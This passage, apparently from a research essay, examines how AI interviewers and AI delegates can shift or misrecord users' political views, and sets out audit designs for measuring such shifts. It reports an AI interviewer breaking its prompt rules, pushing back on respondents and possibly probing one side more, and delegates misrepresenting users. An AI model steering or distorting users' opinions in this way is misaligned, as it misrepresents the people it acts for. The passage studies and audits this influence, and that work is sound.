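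Another possible explanation is the wording of the immigration question. It asks about letting people stay if they meet certain requirements, but doesn't name the requirements. In two of the published interviews, the AI asked people what requirements they had in mind, and they listed things like work and a clean criminal record. People who have just listed their own requirements may read the question as referring to those, and so find it easier to agree without having changed their view of immigration. The tariff question leaves nothing similar unspecified, which would fit the absence of a shift there. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by naming the requirements in the question.

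The results fit less well with a simpler explanation, that talking pushes people further towards the side they already favour. The average answer on immigration was about one point on the supportive side of the middle, so this would have raised it. But it should also have lowered the average on tariffs by a similar amount, because that was nearly as far on the unsupportive side.

Austin and colleagues already have data that could settle part of this, but they left it out of their analysis of the policy answers. The interview-only group had the same conversations and answered the policy questions at the end of the survey, but never saw the line about having thought it through. If this group's answers on immigration were also more supportive than the control group's, the introduction could not be the whole cause.

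The two kinds of movement cause different problems for a delegate. The interview-first shift on immigration went one way on average, like the common push *b* in the earlier formula. The extra changes in the interview-after group may have gone in both directions. The researchers report how many people changed and how far from the middle they ended up, but not how many moved towards each side. If the changes do cancel out, the average in a poll of thousands stays about the same, but each person whose delegate acts on the altered answer is still misrepresented.

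### A fuller record with different contents

As their designers wanted, the interviews got people to say more than the fixed question did. Answers more than doubled in length, with 70 more words per person on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. People also gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration (0.65 to 0.85) and 0.63 more on tariffs (0.53 to 0.72), which would be useful to a delegate that has to argue for them.

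People mentioned about nine of 41 reasons at detectably different rates depending on whether the interview came before or after the yes-or-no policy question. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they answered the policy question first, and protecting jobs if the interview came first. A delegate that stores reasons as free text would have a somewhat different account of the same person depending on when it asked the policy question.

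The interviews also seem to have left fewer people without a position. Among people neutral on tariffs, those who got only the fixed question were more likely than those the AI interviewed to say that they didn't know enough to judge. The researchers think the AI drew more concrete positions out of neutral people, although this rests on only 161 people and on software that groups answers by the words they share. The AI was following a prompt to find out which way such people leaned. Whether it uncovers a hidden leaning or creates one matters a lot for a delegate, because "I don't know enough" might be the most accurate instruction its user can give.

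Satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale with an AI interview than without one, even though the interview-first version took a median of 14.5 minutes, compared with under 7 for the control version, for the same pay. Builders are therefore unlikely to learn from user complaints that a dialogue is changing people's answers.

### How well the AI kept to its instructions

The AI interviewer broke a rule in its prompt in about half of the interviews. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of its verdicts themselves. In over 95% of the cases, the fault was a double-barrelled question, meaning two questions in one. When asked one, a little over 60% of people answered both halves.

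Austin and colleagues regard asking two questions at once as a minor flaw in form, and suggest splitting up the topics or allowing more questions. That is fair for an ordinary survey interview, but the flaw is more serious when a machine will act on the answer. One person in the interview-after group strongly opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay. The AI asked in a single message whether everybody must strictly follow immigration procedures whatever their circumstances, and whether there might be exceptions. The person replied that yes, that was correct. Anyone who knows the person's first answer can guess what they meant, but an AI delegate without that answer could record the reply as support for exceptions.

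More worryingly, the AI corrected people in about 6% of interviews and pushed back against what they said in about 5%. Both figures are probably too high, because when the researchers read the flagged passages, they found that in many of them the AI was asking for examples or adding detail about the topic. Extra detail is not always harmless, however, since it can introduce a consideration that the person had not thought of.

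Four of the roughly 1,300 people who had an interview complained that the AI was biased. The researchers found nothing in the transcripts to support this, and they print all four so that readers can judge. I think the researchers are mostly right. In one transcript, an attorney spends much of the conversation demanding that the AI declare its respect for human law. But another complaint had some basis. The person who had opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay said afterwards that the robot seemed to "really really really" want illegal immigrants to break the law. After the muddled exchange about exceptions, the AI had asked this person once more whether there were any conditions under which they might be open to letting immigrants stay.

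The AI may have repeated itself only because the "yes" was ambiguous. It was also following its prompt, which told it to test whether people were open to counter-arguments. It asked supporters such questions too, including asking someone who favoured letting immigrants stay in what cases they would not support it. Still, asking for exceptions always challenges the view the person has just given, and if the AI does this more often to one side than the other, the average view will shift. The researchers' count of rule-breaking would not include these questions, because they break no rule.

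### What other trials of AI interviewers measured

AI interviewers are already used on a large scale. According to Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Anthropic claimed in March 2026 that its AI interviewer had collected responses from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that the moment-to-moment behavior of these interviewers has received less attention. Most trials have measured the quality of the answers or how much people liked the experience, and neither shows whether anyone's views changed.

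The best recent example is a German study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI interviewed people about migration by text or voice for about ten minutes, with instructions to stay neutral and not steer them. The researchers assigned 1,039 people but analysed 571, because many dropped out and about a quarter of the interviews could not be matched to the survey answers. Participants rated the AI's impartiality well above the midpoint of the scale. That rating is weak evidence that the AI was impartial, given how few people noticed the slant of a biased writing assistant.

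Everyone in the German study took the interview before a standard survey on migration, so the study could not have detected whether the interview changed their survey answers, even if it had moved every answer by six points. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people answered the survey in a "primed state", and recommend that later studies randomise the order to measure the effect.

They also object that a fixed survey is not neutral either, because its ready-made answers can give people new ideas. On this view, which applies to Austin and colleagues' experiment, a difference between the interview-first group and the rest shows that the two instruments give different results, but not which is wrong. Austin and colleagues concede much the same, writing that researchers have no clear way to say which answer is the "true" attitude. The objection is sound, but it leaves a delegate's builder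 with a problem, because somebody still has to decide which answer to use when two reasonable ways of asking lead to different votes.

OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German study's fieldwork, and the researchers tried it with the prompts they had developed for GPT-4o. GPT-5 interviewed markedly worse, letting conversations wander and asking too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. If a builder checks a dialogue for neutrality and then upgrades the model, the earlier check doesn't cover the new model.

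An earlier study with the same main title, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), compared AI and human interviewers on how well they followed the interview guide and how good the answers were, rather than on whether they changed people's political views. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI that conducted a real 123-question opinion survey by phone. Of the people who completed it, 86% described the experience as neutral or positive.

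In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) studied how faithfully a chatbot records what people tell it. In their web survey of 1,800 people, the chatbot sorted open answers into categories on the spot. Some participants then got a follow-up question to confirm the category, others got one asking for more detail or a more relevant answer, and a control group got none (described in the paper's appendix). The researchers assessed the accuracy of the categories, the quality of the answers and people's experience of the survey, but did not set out to measure attitude change.

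The chatbot sorted the answers moderately well, but it assigned somewhat too many categories because people tended to agree with whatever it proposed. If a delegate read its summary back to its user and asked whether it was correct, the user would also tend to agree, and any recording error would then look like a confirmed instruction.

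## Where an elicitation dialogue can change the answer

A false confirmation of this kind comes near the end of a dialogue, but the record can start to drift from the user's views much earlier. It can also drift after the dialogue, when the delegate speaks on a matter the user never mentioned. Theories of how people answer survey questions help explain why even a polite question with no argument in it can change the reply.

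### How people arrive at an answer

The most widely accepted account of how people answer questions, which Austin and colleagues take from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors, has four stages. People first work out what the question means (comprehension), then recall relevant information (retrieval), weigh it up (judgment), and fit the result to the answers on offer (response), sometimes adjusting it to sound acceptable.

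Suppose an agent asks a parent whether the government should ban social media for under-15s. The parent has to decide whether "social media" includes the family group chat. They may remember a news story about self-harm, and also a cousin abroad whom their child couldn't message under a ban. After weighing these, they reply that they suppose so, though they don't like the state deciding. On a questionnaire, they would then have to tick a box. A chat like Habermolt's has no boxes, so the model completes this last stage for them by classifying the reply as support or not.

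A question can probably change the answer most during retrieval. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assume that most people have mixed views on most political issues and answer from whatever comes to mind most easily, rather than holding a ready opinion on each survey item. This would explain why people's answers vary a lot from one survey to the next and why trivial changes to a questionnaire can alter the results, both of which had long troubled pollsters.

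Blumenau writes Zaller's version of the model as an average, V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_J)/J, where V is the answer, J is the number of considerations that come to mind, and each v is how far one of them pushes the person towards or away from the policy. If the person draws at random from considerations whose values have variance σ², the answer has variance σ²/J. Someone who thinks of eight considerations should therefore give steadier answers than someone who thinks of two. Zaller believed that most people answer survey questions in haste, using one or two considerations.

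### The parent and the social media ban

Low and Duys describe a parent who leans for or against the ban depending on the agent's question. They give no numbers, so suppose the parent holds ten considerations. Four favour the ban and count as 1 each, four oppose it and count as −1 each, and two are neutral and count as 0. The average, on a scale from −1 to 1, is (4 − 4)/10 = 0.

Now the agent asks how worried the parent is about children's mental health online, which brings the four considerations in favour to mind more easily. If each of these has double weight, the average becomes (8 − 4)/14 = 0.29, where 14 is the total weight of all ten considerations. A question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online would instead double the weight of the four opposing considerations, and the average would be −0.29. The parent ends up on opposite sides in the two interviews, though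 neither contained an argument or a new fact.

The doubling is an assumption and probably overstates the effect. Moving from 0 to 0.29 equals 14 points on a 100-point scale, about what the AI persuaders achieved in the comparison with expert humans, using dozens of factual claims per conversation. For a parent this evenly split, only about a third more weight on one side would produce a shift of 6 points, like the one Austin and colleagues found on immigration. That smaller shift, from 0 to 0.12, is still enough to change a vote. Habermolt's prompt asks for a clear claim and forbids hedges, so an agent could write "supports a ban" at 0.12 as readily as at 0.29.

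If the parent answers from a single consideration, as Zaller thought people often do, the question makes that consideration more likely to favour the ban. Before the question, the parent has a 40% chance of thinking of a reason for the ban and a 40% chance of thinking of a reason against it. If the question doubles the weight on reasons in favour, the chances become 57% and 29%.

In this model, a one-sided question can change the answer more than a new argument can. If the agent gave the parent one new reason for the ban and left the other weights unchanged, the average would rise only to (5 − 4)/11 = 0.09. A builder who removes every argument from a dialogue but keeps a one-sided opening question may therefore leave the larger risk in place.

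Asking both questions may not restore the balance either. Suppose the agent asks about mental health first, and the weight of the reasons in favour fades from 2 to 1.5 by the time it has asked about state power. The average is then (6 − 8)/16 = −0.13, so the reasons raised by the later question outweigh the earlier ones.

People with a settled view are harder to move. A parent with nine considerations in favour and one against starts with a score of 0.8. Doubling the weight of the one against lowers the score to 0.64, still firmly in favour. Zaller later wrote that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. The risk that a delegate will change its user's view is greatest on matters the user has mixed feelings about or has barely considered.

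### The same values, asked about differently

We can't directly observe the considerations in a parent's mind, so it is hard to prove that a question changed the answer while the parent's values stayed the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people what to value. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training AI in which people compare two pieces of behaviour and an algorithm infers from their choices what they want. This estimate is called a reward function.

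The participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move costs a point, each coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules and judged the same pairs, but the researchers gave each of three groups a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
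- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

These can have different answers. For example, a vehicle that picks up coins while driving away from its destination may be ahead on points even though it chose a bad route.

The question about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices towards the path that had earned more points so far. The effect was small but statistically significant. The question about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Algorithms trained on answers to either of these questions learned near-optimal behaviour more often than those trained on answers to the plain question, provided that they interpreted the answers in the way that matched the question.

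In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and tried the wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?". They hoped this wording would make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up. Choices moved that way, but not significantly, and there was a significant shift towards the path with better decisions, which was not the aim. The researchers had chosen their wordings carefully and still could not predict the effect, so anyone building a delegate should test a question on people rather than rely on reading it for bias.

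Different answers to the three questions are not in themselves a distortion, because the questions ask about different things. The same applies to the parent, who can honestly worry about mental health and also dislike state control. The problem arises when the algorithm treats every answer as a plain preference, or when a delegate records an answer about worry as support for a ban. The evidence is thin and indirect. Each group had only nine or ten people, and they were labelling a vehicle's behaviour rather than briefing a delegate on their political views. Wording experiments with real policy questions are closer to a delegate's work.

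Revel and Pénigaud argue more broadly in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, and that attempts to record them objectively seldom succeed. If so, no wording will reveal the parent's one true opinion of the ban, but a builder can still find out how much the answer depends on the wording.

### Talking oneself into a view

After the parent answers, the agent will usually ask why. Explaining their answer may itself affect the parent's views, because people can come to believe a position by arguing for it. Psychologists call this *self-persuasion*.

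Some of the best evidence comes from debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that experienced debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and grew more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate with the other side and when the reward for accurate beliefs was ten times larger. An earlier version of the paper reports that debaters had become more willing to donate to charities aligned with their side before the debate even began, so preparing the case was enough to produce the change.

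An agent that asks for someone's strongest reason is making a similar request, but the parent, unlike a debater, picks their own side and isn't trying to beat anyone. Giving reasons would therefore be more likely to harden a slight leaning than to reverse it. This is a danger for a delegate because the leaning may have come from the agent's previous question. Some interviewers use the technique on purpose. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked reflective questions so that people would convince themselves of a new position.

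A related influence is the desire to be consistent. Austin and colleagues point out that people often justify an opinion they have already given, and search their memory mainly for things that confirm it. A parent who has just said yes may leave out the cousin abroad when the agent asks for more detail. In practice, this effect is hard to distinguish from self-persuasion, because in both cases the person's reasons in the transcript support their first answer.

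Blumenau's British experiment is the best evidence against all this. In January 2022, 3,010 people each answered questions on four of six issues, including the minimum wage and transgender rights. Half of them first had to think very carefully and write down as many reasons as possible for their view. They spent a median of 69 seconds on each issue before choosing a policy, compared with 6 seconds for the rest. Blumenau surveyed most of the participants again in May and June.

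Thinking of more reasons did not make people's answers more stable, although Zaller's model of how reasons drive opinions suggests it should have. The correlation between people's first and second answers differed by 0.007 between the two groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.049. Giving reasons also did not change how much people disagreed with one another. It did not shift them to the left or right on average, although some individual issues showed very small differences. In a similar test in 1987, Zaller and Feldman asked some Americans to stop and think before answering. They found no gain in stability, but the test, with 450 people and three issues, was too small to be conclusive.

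Blumenau thinks the results fit better with a rival theory, in which people react to an issue by instinct and find reasons afterwards. On that theory, asking people to explain an opinion should change it little, except perhaps to make it more extreme. Blumenau also allows that people may average their considerations but use the same ones every time. Their opinions would then change less than those of the parent in the example, perhaps even after a one-sided question.

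The British experiment leaves part of the question open for delegates. Nobody chose a policy both before and after giving reasons in the same session, so the group averages could hide it if giving reasons hardened one person's view and softened another's. People typed about 15 to 22 words per issue, while Austin and colleagues' interviewer drew out dozens more. Most importantly, Blumenau's prompt asked for reasons without naming a side. The experiment therefore tested whether more thought changes an opinion, whereas the question about mental health directs the parent's thoughts to one side of the issue. A plain "why?" is probably one of the safer questions an agent can ask, if the question before it was fair.

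### The dialogue step by step

In the table below, evidence is "direct" if it comes from an AI interviewer, a survey chatbot or a delegate, and "by analogy" if it comes from another setting.

| Step | How it can move the record | What the transcript shows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of issues | Thoughts about one issue carry over to the next, and issues the agent skips leave gaps | The issues it raised, but not those it passed over | By analogy, from a survey experiment, and weak |
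| Question wording | Some considerations come to mind more easily than others | The wording, but not what the person would have said to another version | By analogy, from people labelling behaviour in a game |
| Background information | The person gains new considerations or gives more weight to old ones | The facts it gave, but not those it left out | By analogy, from a discussion partner and from the game |
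| Follow-up probes | The person builds up one side or has to answer an objection | Every probe, though a bias may appear only across many transcripts | Direct, for interviews as a whole |
| Reactions to answers | The person learns which answers the agent seems to welcome | The reaction, which may look harmless on its own | Direct for how often some reactions occur, none for their effect |
| Summary read back | The person accepts the model's version of their view | The summary and the person's agreement | Direct for recording errors, by analogy for lasting changes of view |
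| Entry written to memory | The model omits, sharpens or misreads what the person said | Nothing, unless the auditor compares it with the saved entry | Direct, but only a description of how Habermolt works |
| Inference to issues never discussed | The model's default stance fills the gaps | Nothing, because no conversation took place | Direct for how alike the opinions are, not for how accurate |

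**Choice of issues.** Someone who supports higher taxes on the rich because the poor don't have enough to live on might remember that reason when the agent moves on to unemployment benefits. Blumenau tested for this carry-over and found that giving reasons made people's positions slightly more consistent across issues, raising the average correlation by 0.086 in one sample but only 0.005 in another. The effect was no stronger for pairs of issues that Blumenau expected to share reasons. The order of topics therefore seems a smaller concern than the questions themselves. An auditor needs a log of the issues the agent could have raised to see which ones it skipped.

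**Question wording** can change a person's answer. An auditor who reads every question in a single transcript can't tell whether this happened, because the transcript doesn't show how the person would have answered other questions the agent could have asked. To find out, the builder has to give different people different versions and compare their answers.

**Background information.** Many people will need a proposal explained before they can give a view on it. In an experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), some Americans discussed a policy proposal for three minutes with a chatbot that had no special instructions and behaved as an informative model would. They then recorded support or opposition. A control group did the same without a chat. The paper concludes that language models influence political attitudes, but other participants talked to versions with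 different instructions, so this conclusion does not show how far the uninstructed model moved people.

Even showing people a single number can change their choices. In another of their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed a score beside each path. For one group it was the points the vehicle had collected, and for another it measured how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best ones. Nobody was told to use the score. Compared with people who saw no score, both groups made choices that were clearly more in line with the one they saw. Each group had about 40 people. A cost estimate next to a ballot measure might similarly make cost the obvious thing to judge the measure on.

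The direct evidence is strongest for follow-up probes, because Austin and colleagues compared AI interviews with a single fixed "why" question. Their AI went deeper into what people had said in about 99% of interviews and widened the discussion in about 70%. A wider discussion gives the AI more chances to introduce its own considerations. The researchers found that the AI used similar language from one interview to the next, but this doesn't show that supporters and opponents faced equally hard questions.

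**Reactions to answers.** An AI might reply "that makes sense" to someone who supports a ban and "could you say more about that?" to someone who opposes it. Both replies are polite, so an auditor who read one transcript would see nothing wrong. Austin and colleagues checked for corrections and pushback, which would not have caught an AI that was warmer to one side. Detecting that difference requires comparing many transcripts, sorted by the view the person expressed. No study described here has measured whether the difference in warmth changes people's answers.

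People agree too easily when an AI reads back a wrong summary of their views, as they did with the categories in the survey by Barari and colleagues. The wrong summary may also change their minds. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that people's views shifted after researchers secretly altered their survey answers. An auditor should therefore compare the summary with what the person said before it, and give little weight to the "yes" that follows.

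**Entry written to memory.** Habermolt's safeguard against misrepresentation comes too late to catch a mistake at this step. Each week the platform emails users about the one action by their agent that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues explain that the model judges this by comparing the action with the agent's memory of the user. If the memory wrongly says that the parent opposes a ban, an opinion against the ban will match it and look safe. A better check would compare the memory with the interview transcript.

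**Inference to issues never discussed.** The opinions that Habermolt's agents write from memory alone are similar to one another. Low and colleagues say this similarity could arise in four places: the interview, the way the model turns the interview into an opinion, the choice of what to save, and the choice of which deliberations to join. They can't tell from their data which matters most.

Mistakes at this stage are also the most tedious to undo. If the parent corrects the memory, only the opinions the agent submits afterwards will reflect the correction. The parent would have to find and edit the earlier ones by hand, and an active agent may have submitted many.

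## Measuring the shift against a baseline

Transcripts alone do not reveal most of these effects, so to measure an opinion shift, an auditor has to ask people the same questions before and after the dialogue, and also ask those questions of similar people who never had the dialogue.

### The procedure

Suppose the auditor wants to find out whether a delegate's interview moves people on the proposed ban on social media for under-15s. The steps, in order, are:

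1. Write a few fixed questions, each close to the decision the delegate will have to take. For the ban, people might rate the statement "The government should ban social media for under-15s" on seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Choose one main question and write down the planned analysis before anyone answers.
2. Add a separate "no opinion" answer to each question, and ask how sure people are of their answer and how much the issue matters to them.
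3. Collect everyone's baseline answers on a plain form outside the chat.
4. Assign people at random either to the dialogue or to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated or just fill in a questionnaire.
5. Ask everyone the same questions again, on the same form, straight afterwards.
6. Ask both groups once more several weeks later.

The "no opinion" answer matters because a dialogue can create a view as well as change one. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in the dialogue group choose "no opinion" beforehand and 10 do so afterwards. Of the 30 who have taken a side, 22 support the ban and 8 oppose it. An analyst who averages only the people who gave an opinion both times leaves out all 30 and may report no shift, even though net support for the ban has risen by 14 people. The analyst therefore needs to compare the share of people without an opinion separately between the groups.

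The questions about certainty and importance can detect changes even when someone's position stays the same. Someone may choose "somewhat agree" both times but go from "not at all sure" to "very sure" after explaining the answer to an agent. A delegate that argues on that person's behalf would probably argue harder as a result.

The baseline has to come first, because people's memory of their earlier views is unreliable, as the writing-assistant experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggested. It can come shortly before the second measurement. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six published political experiments on 13,163 Americans and varied how much other material separated the first question from the second. Each extra item in between lowered the measured effect by about 1.4% of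 its average size. This drop is tiny, and it runs against the usual worry about asking too soon, which often leads researchers to put the questions as far apart as they can in the hope that people will forget their first answer. A builder can therefore fit the baseline into a sign-up process that takes a few minutes.

### Choosing what the control group does

Comparison with a control group that only fills in a questionnaire measures the full effect of the dialogue, including any effect of chatting with an AI at all. To isolate the effect of discussing the issue, researchers can have the control group chat with the AI about something else.

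Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) chose the second kind for *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on 65 policy proposals, covering 12 topics, before and after a conversation with one of six widely used models. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, so a pleasant chat with one might have changed people's answers whatever they discussed. The researchers therefore had a quarter of the participants talk to the model about travel. They also told the model to discuss nothing else, because people who had just answered policy questions might have steered the conversation back to policy.

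This experiment also helps fill the gap in evidence on models that nobody has told to take a side. In the policy conversations, the only standing instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker, and participants treated it as a discussion partner. Hewitt and colleagues found that views shifted significantly compared with the control group, though modestly compared with experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade. They found no significant overall difference between the six models on any topic. The comparison on US emissions targets gave p = 0.01, but one such result among 12 topics is not very surprising, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

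An audit can underestimate the shift if it saves money by giving everyone both the interview and the travel chat, in random order, and comparing each person's answers after the two. The first conversation may still affect answers after the second, which is called carryover. Suppose the interview raises support for the ban by 0.3 points and the effect lasts through the travel chat. People who had the interview first give the same answer both times, while people who had it second show the full 0.3 difference. The average is 0.15, half the true shift.

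Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the general version of this result. If average carryover differs between the two orders, combining both periods biases the estimate by half of that difference. They also warn against running a statistical test for carryover and combining the data if the test finds none, because the test has low statistical power. When they took real data on support for welfare spending and lowered one group's second answers by 0.20 on a three-point scale, the test did not detect the change. They still endorse the design where researchers have good grounds to expect equal carryover. An interview that gets people to think about an issue and a chat about holidays are unlikely to have equal carryover, so separate groups are safer here.

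### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

With separate groups, the estimate of the opinion shift is

shift = (average after − average before, with the dialogue) − (average after − average before, without it).

For example, if average support for the ban rises from 4.1 to 4.6 in the dialogue group and from 4.0 to 4.1 in the control group, the estimated shift is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. Without the control group, the estimate would be 0.5 points.

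The control group's change of 0.1 might come from answering the question a second time, or from thinking about the issue in between. In the follow-up weeks later, a change might come from a news story about teenagers and phones. Both groups have these experiences, so subtracting the control group's change from the other group's removes their effects, apart from chance differences.

A before-and-after comparison is most misleading for people with extreme views. Some people who choose "strongly disagree" do so partly by chance, and their answers drift back towards the average when they are asked again. If the average answer is 4 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, people who first chose 1 will average about 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6 the second time, even with no conversation in between. An auditor could then report that the interview "softened" the strongest opponents by 0.6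 points when the whole change was retest noise. Opponents in the control group drift back in the same way, so comparing the interviewed opponents with them solves the problem.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how widely people's answers varied, using the standard deviation, which rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 from before to after the policy conversations. That rise was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The evidence that talking to a chatbot pushes people's views further apart is therefore weaker than the before-and-after comparison alone suggests. Some of the rise may have had nothing to do with discussing policy, or the control group, with only a quarter of the participants, may have been too small to show a real difference.

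Asking people whether a conversation changed their minds is no substitute for a control group. About 44% of participants in the policy conversations said it had. Jordan and colleagues compared such reports with people's actual answers. In their three experiments with separate groups, 30% of people gave a different answer the second time. Of those, half said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction from the actual change.

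### How many people the audit needs

The number of people in an audit affects how small a shift it can detect. For example, an audit might have 200 people in each group and a seven-point question, with a standard deviation of 1.8 between people's answers and a correlation of 0.8 between their first and second answers when nothing happens in between. The standard deviation is realistic, though perhaps slightly low, since it was 1.94 for immigration and 1.85 for tariffs in the survey by Austin and colleagues. The correlation is an assumption that the auditor should check in the control group.

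The calculation has three steps. The standard deviation of one person's change is

1.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 1.14.

The estimate compares the average change in two groups of 200, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

1.14 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.11.

The true shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.32 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. A 0.32-point shift equals about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

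An audit of this size would probably have caught a shift like the 0.35 points that Austin and colleagues found on immigration. It would usually miss a shift of 2 points out of 100, which is 0.12 on the seven-point scale and enough to reverse a close vote. The numbers depend heavily on how consistently people answer:

| Correlation between first and second answers | Standard deviation of one person's change | Smallest detectable shift with 200 per group | People per group needed to detect 0.12 |
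|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.61 | 0.45 | about 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.32 | about 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.23 | about 700 |

A builder therefore cannot conclude that the dialogue is safe because a small audit found no significant shift. If the estimate is 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.32, which includes both no effect and an effect large enough to change many votes. To claim that an interview is neutral, a builder should state the largest acceptable shift before the audit, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit in both directions.

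Testing many questions raises the risk of false alarms. With ten unrelated questions and no real effects, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Dividing the significance threshold by ten removes most of the false alarms but raises the smallest detectable shift from 0.32 to about 0.42. The auditor therefore chooses one main question at the start.

The follow-up weeks later needs more people than the first measurement, because persuasive effects fade and some participants never return. If 40% of a 0.35-point shift remains after a month, about the same share as in the British persuasion experiments, the auditor needs roughly 1,000 returning people per group to detect the remaining 0.14 points. If more people drop out of the dialogue group than the control group, as happened on tariffs in the interview experiment, the two groups may then differ in ways that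 random assignment no longer balances.

An audit can show that the dialogue shifts answers across a group, but not whether it moved a particular person. A parent who goes from 4 to 5 on the ban has changed by less than the 1.14 points that count as an ordinary change without any interview. Even a two-point change falls within the range that noise would produce in about 95% of people.

Asking several questions about the same issue helps a little. If the auditor averages the answers to four questions with independent errors, the standard deviation of the noise in one person's change halves to 0.57, and a two-point change stands out. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the interview caused the change, because nobody can observe the same parent on the same day without the interview.

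### When opposite movements cancel

The formula for the shift uses averages, so it misses a dialogue that pushes some people one way and others the other way. Three further measures help to find such movements. For each person:

- *Absolute change* is the distance between the first and second answer, regardless of direction.
- *Change in extremity* is how much further the second answer is from the midpoint of the scale than the first. It is negative if the person has moved towards the middle.

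*Change in spread* applies to the whole group. It is the standard deviation of the answers afterwards minus the standard deviation before.

Suppose four people rate the ban on a scale from −3 to 3. Two start at −1 and two at 1. The table shows how three different interviews might affect their ratings, ignoring noise.

| Interview | Answers afterwards | Average | Average absolute change | Change in spread | Average change in extremity |
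|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardens views | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Softens views | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reverses views | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average stays at zero in every row. The third interview is the worst for a delegate's users, because all four people have changed sides and every delegate would vote the opposite way from before. Yet the spread, the extremity and the vote count, two against two, are the same as at the start, so of these measures only absolute change shows the shift.

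Spread and extremity can also change independently. If four people all start at 1 and end at 2, each view has become more extreme but the group is no more divided. A report that an interview "polarises" people should specify whether their views became more extreme or more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues measured an increase in spread, which apparently did not follow party lines, since the gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed (+0.03, p = 0.71).

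Retest noise inflates absolute change, as it did for the budgets in the trial by Anthis and colleagues. In the hypothetical audit, the control group's answers would change by about 0.9 points on average even if nothing had affected them, so the auditor has to subtract the control group's average absolute change from the dialogue group's. *DeliberationBench* reports average absolute changes of 0.94 points for questions on US politics and 1.30 for questions on chatbots, both on a scale from 0 to 10. These averages include the same kind of noise, so they are weak evidence of influence by themselves.

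This comparison is not very sensitive. Suppose an interview moves half of the people up half a point and the other half down half a point. Noise hides most of that movement, so the average absolute change rises by only about 0.09. With 200 people per group, the audit can reliably detect only a rise of about 0.19 or more. It would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a rise of 0.09, although it would easily detect a half-point shift if everyone moved in the same direction.

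If the auditor has some idea of who might move which way, a better method is to divide people by their baseline answers or another characteristic recorded beforehand. In one of the experiments that Jordan and colleagues repeated, they told some people that Democrats tend to support importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it. An average over everyone could have hidden the effect, because the researchers expected the two parties to react in opposite directions. They measured the gap between the parties instead, and in their most representative sample the information widened it by 12.5 points out of 100. An auditor might likewise separate people who began in favour of the ban from those who began against it, and compare each group with its counterparts in the control group.

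### Whether the baseline affects the result

Asking people for their view before the interview may change how the interview affects them. A parent who has just ticked "somewhat agree" may want to stay consistent, and so change their view less than they otherwise would. The question might also alert them to the issue and make them more responsive. In either case, the audit would measure the interview's effect on people who had already answered a question, which may differ from its effect on those who had not.

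For years, this worry led most political scientists to measure opinions only after an experiment. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested the worry in six studies and found that designs with repeated questions tended to give the same results as the usual designs, with much greater precision. The paper persuaded many researchers to add a baseline.

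The larger test by Jordan and colleagues was less favourable. They randomly varied whether people answered a baseline question and found that asking one reduced the measured effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). When they told members of one online panel that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget, support for foreign aid rose by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who weren't asked a baseline question, but by only 6.8 among those who were. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still reports a consistent reduction and largely recommends asking beforehand.

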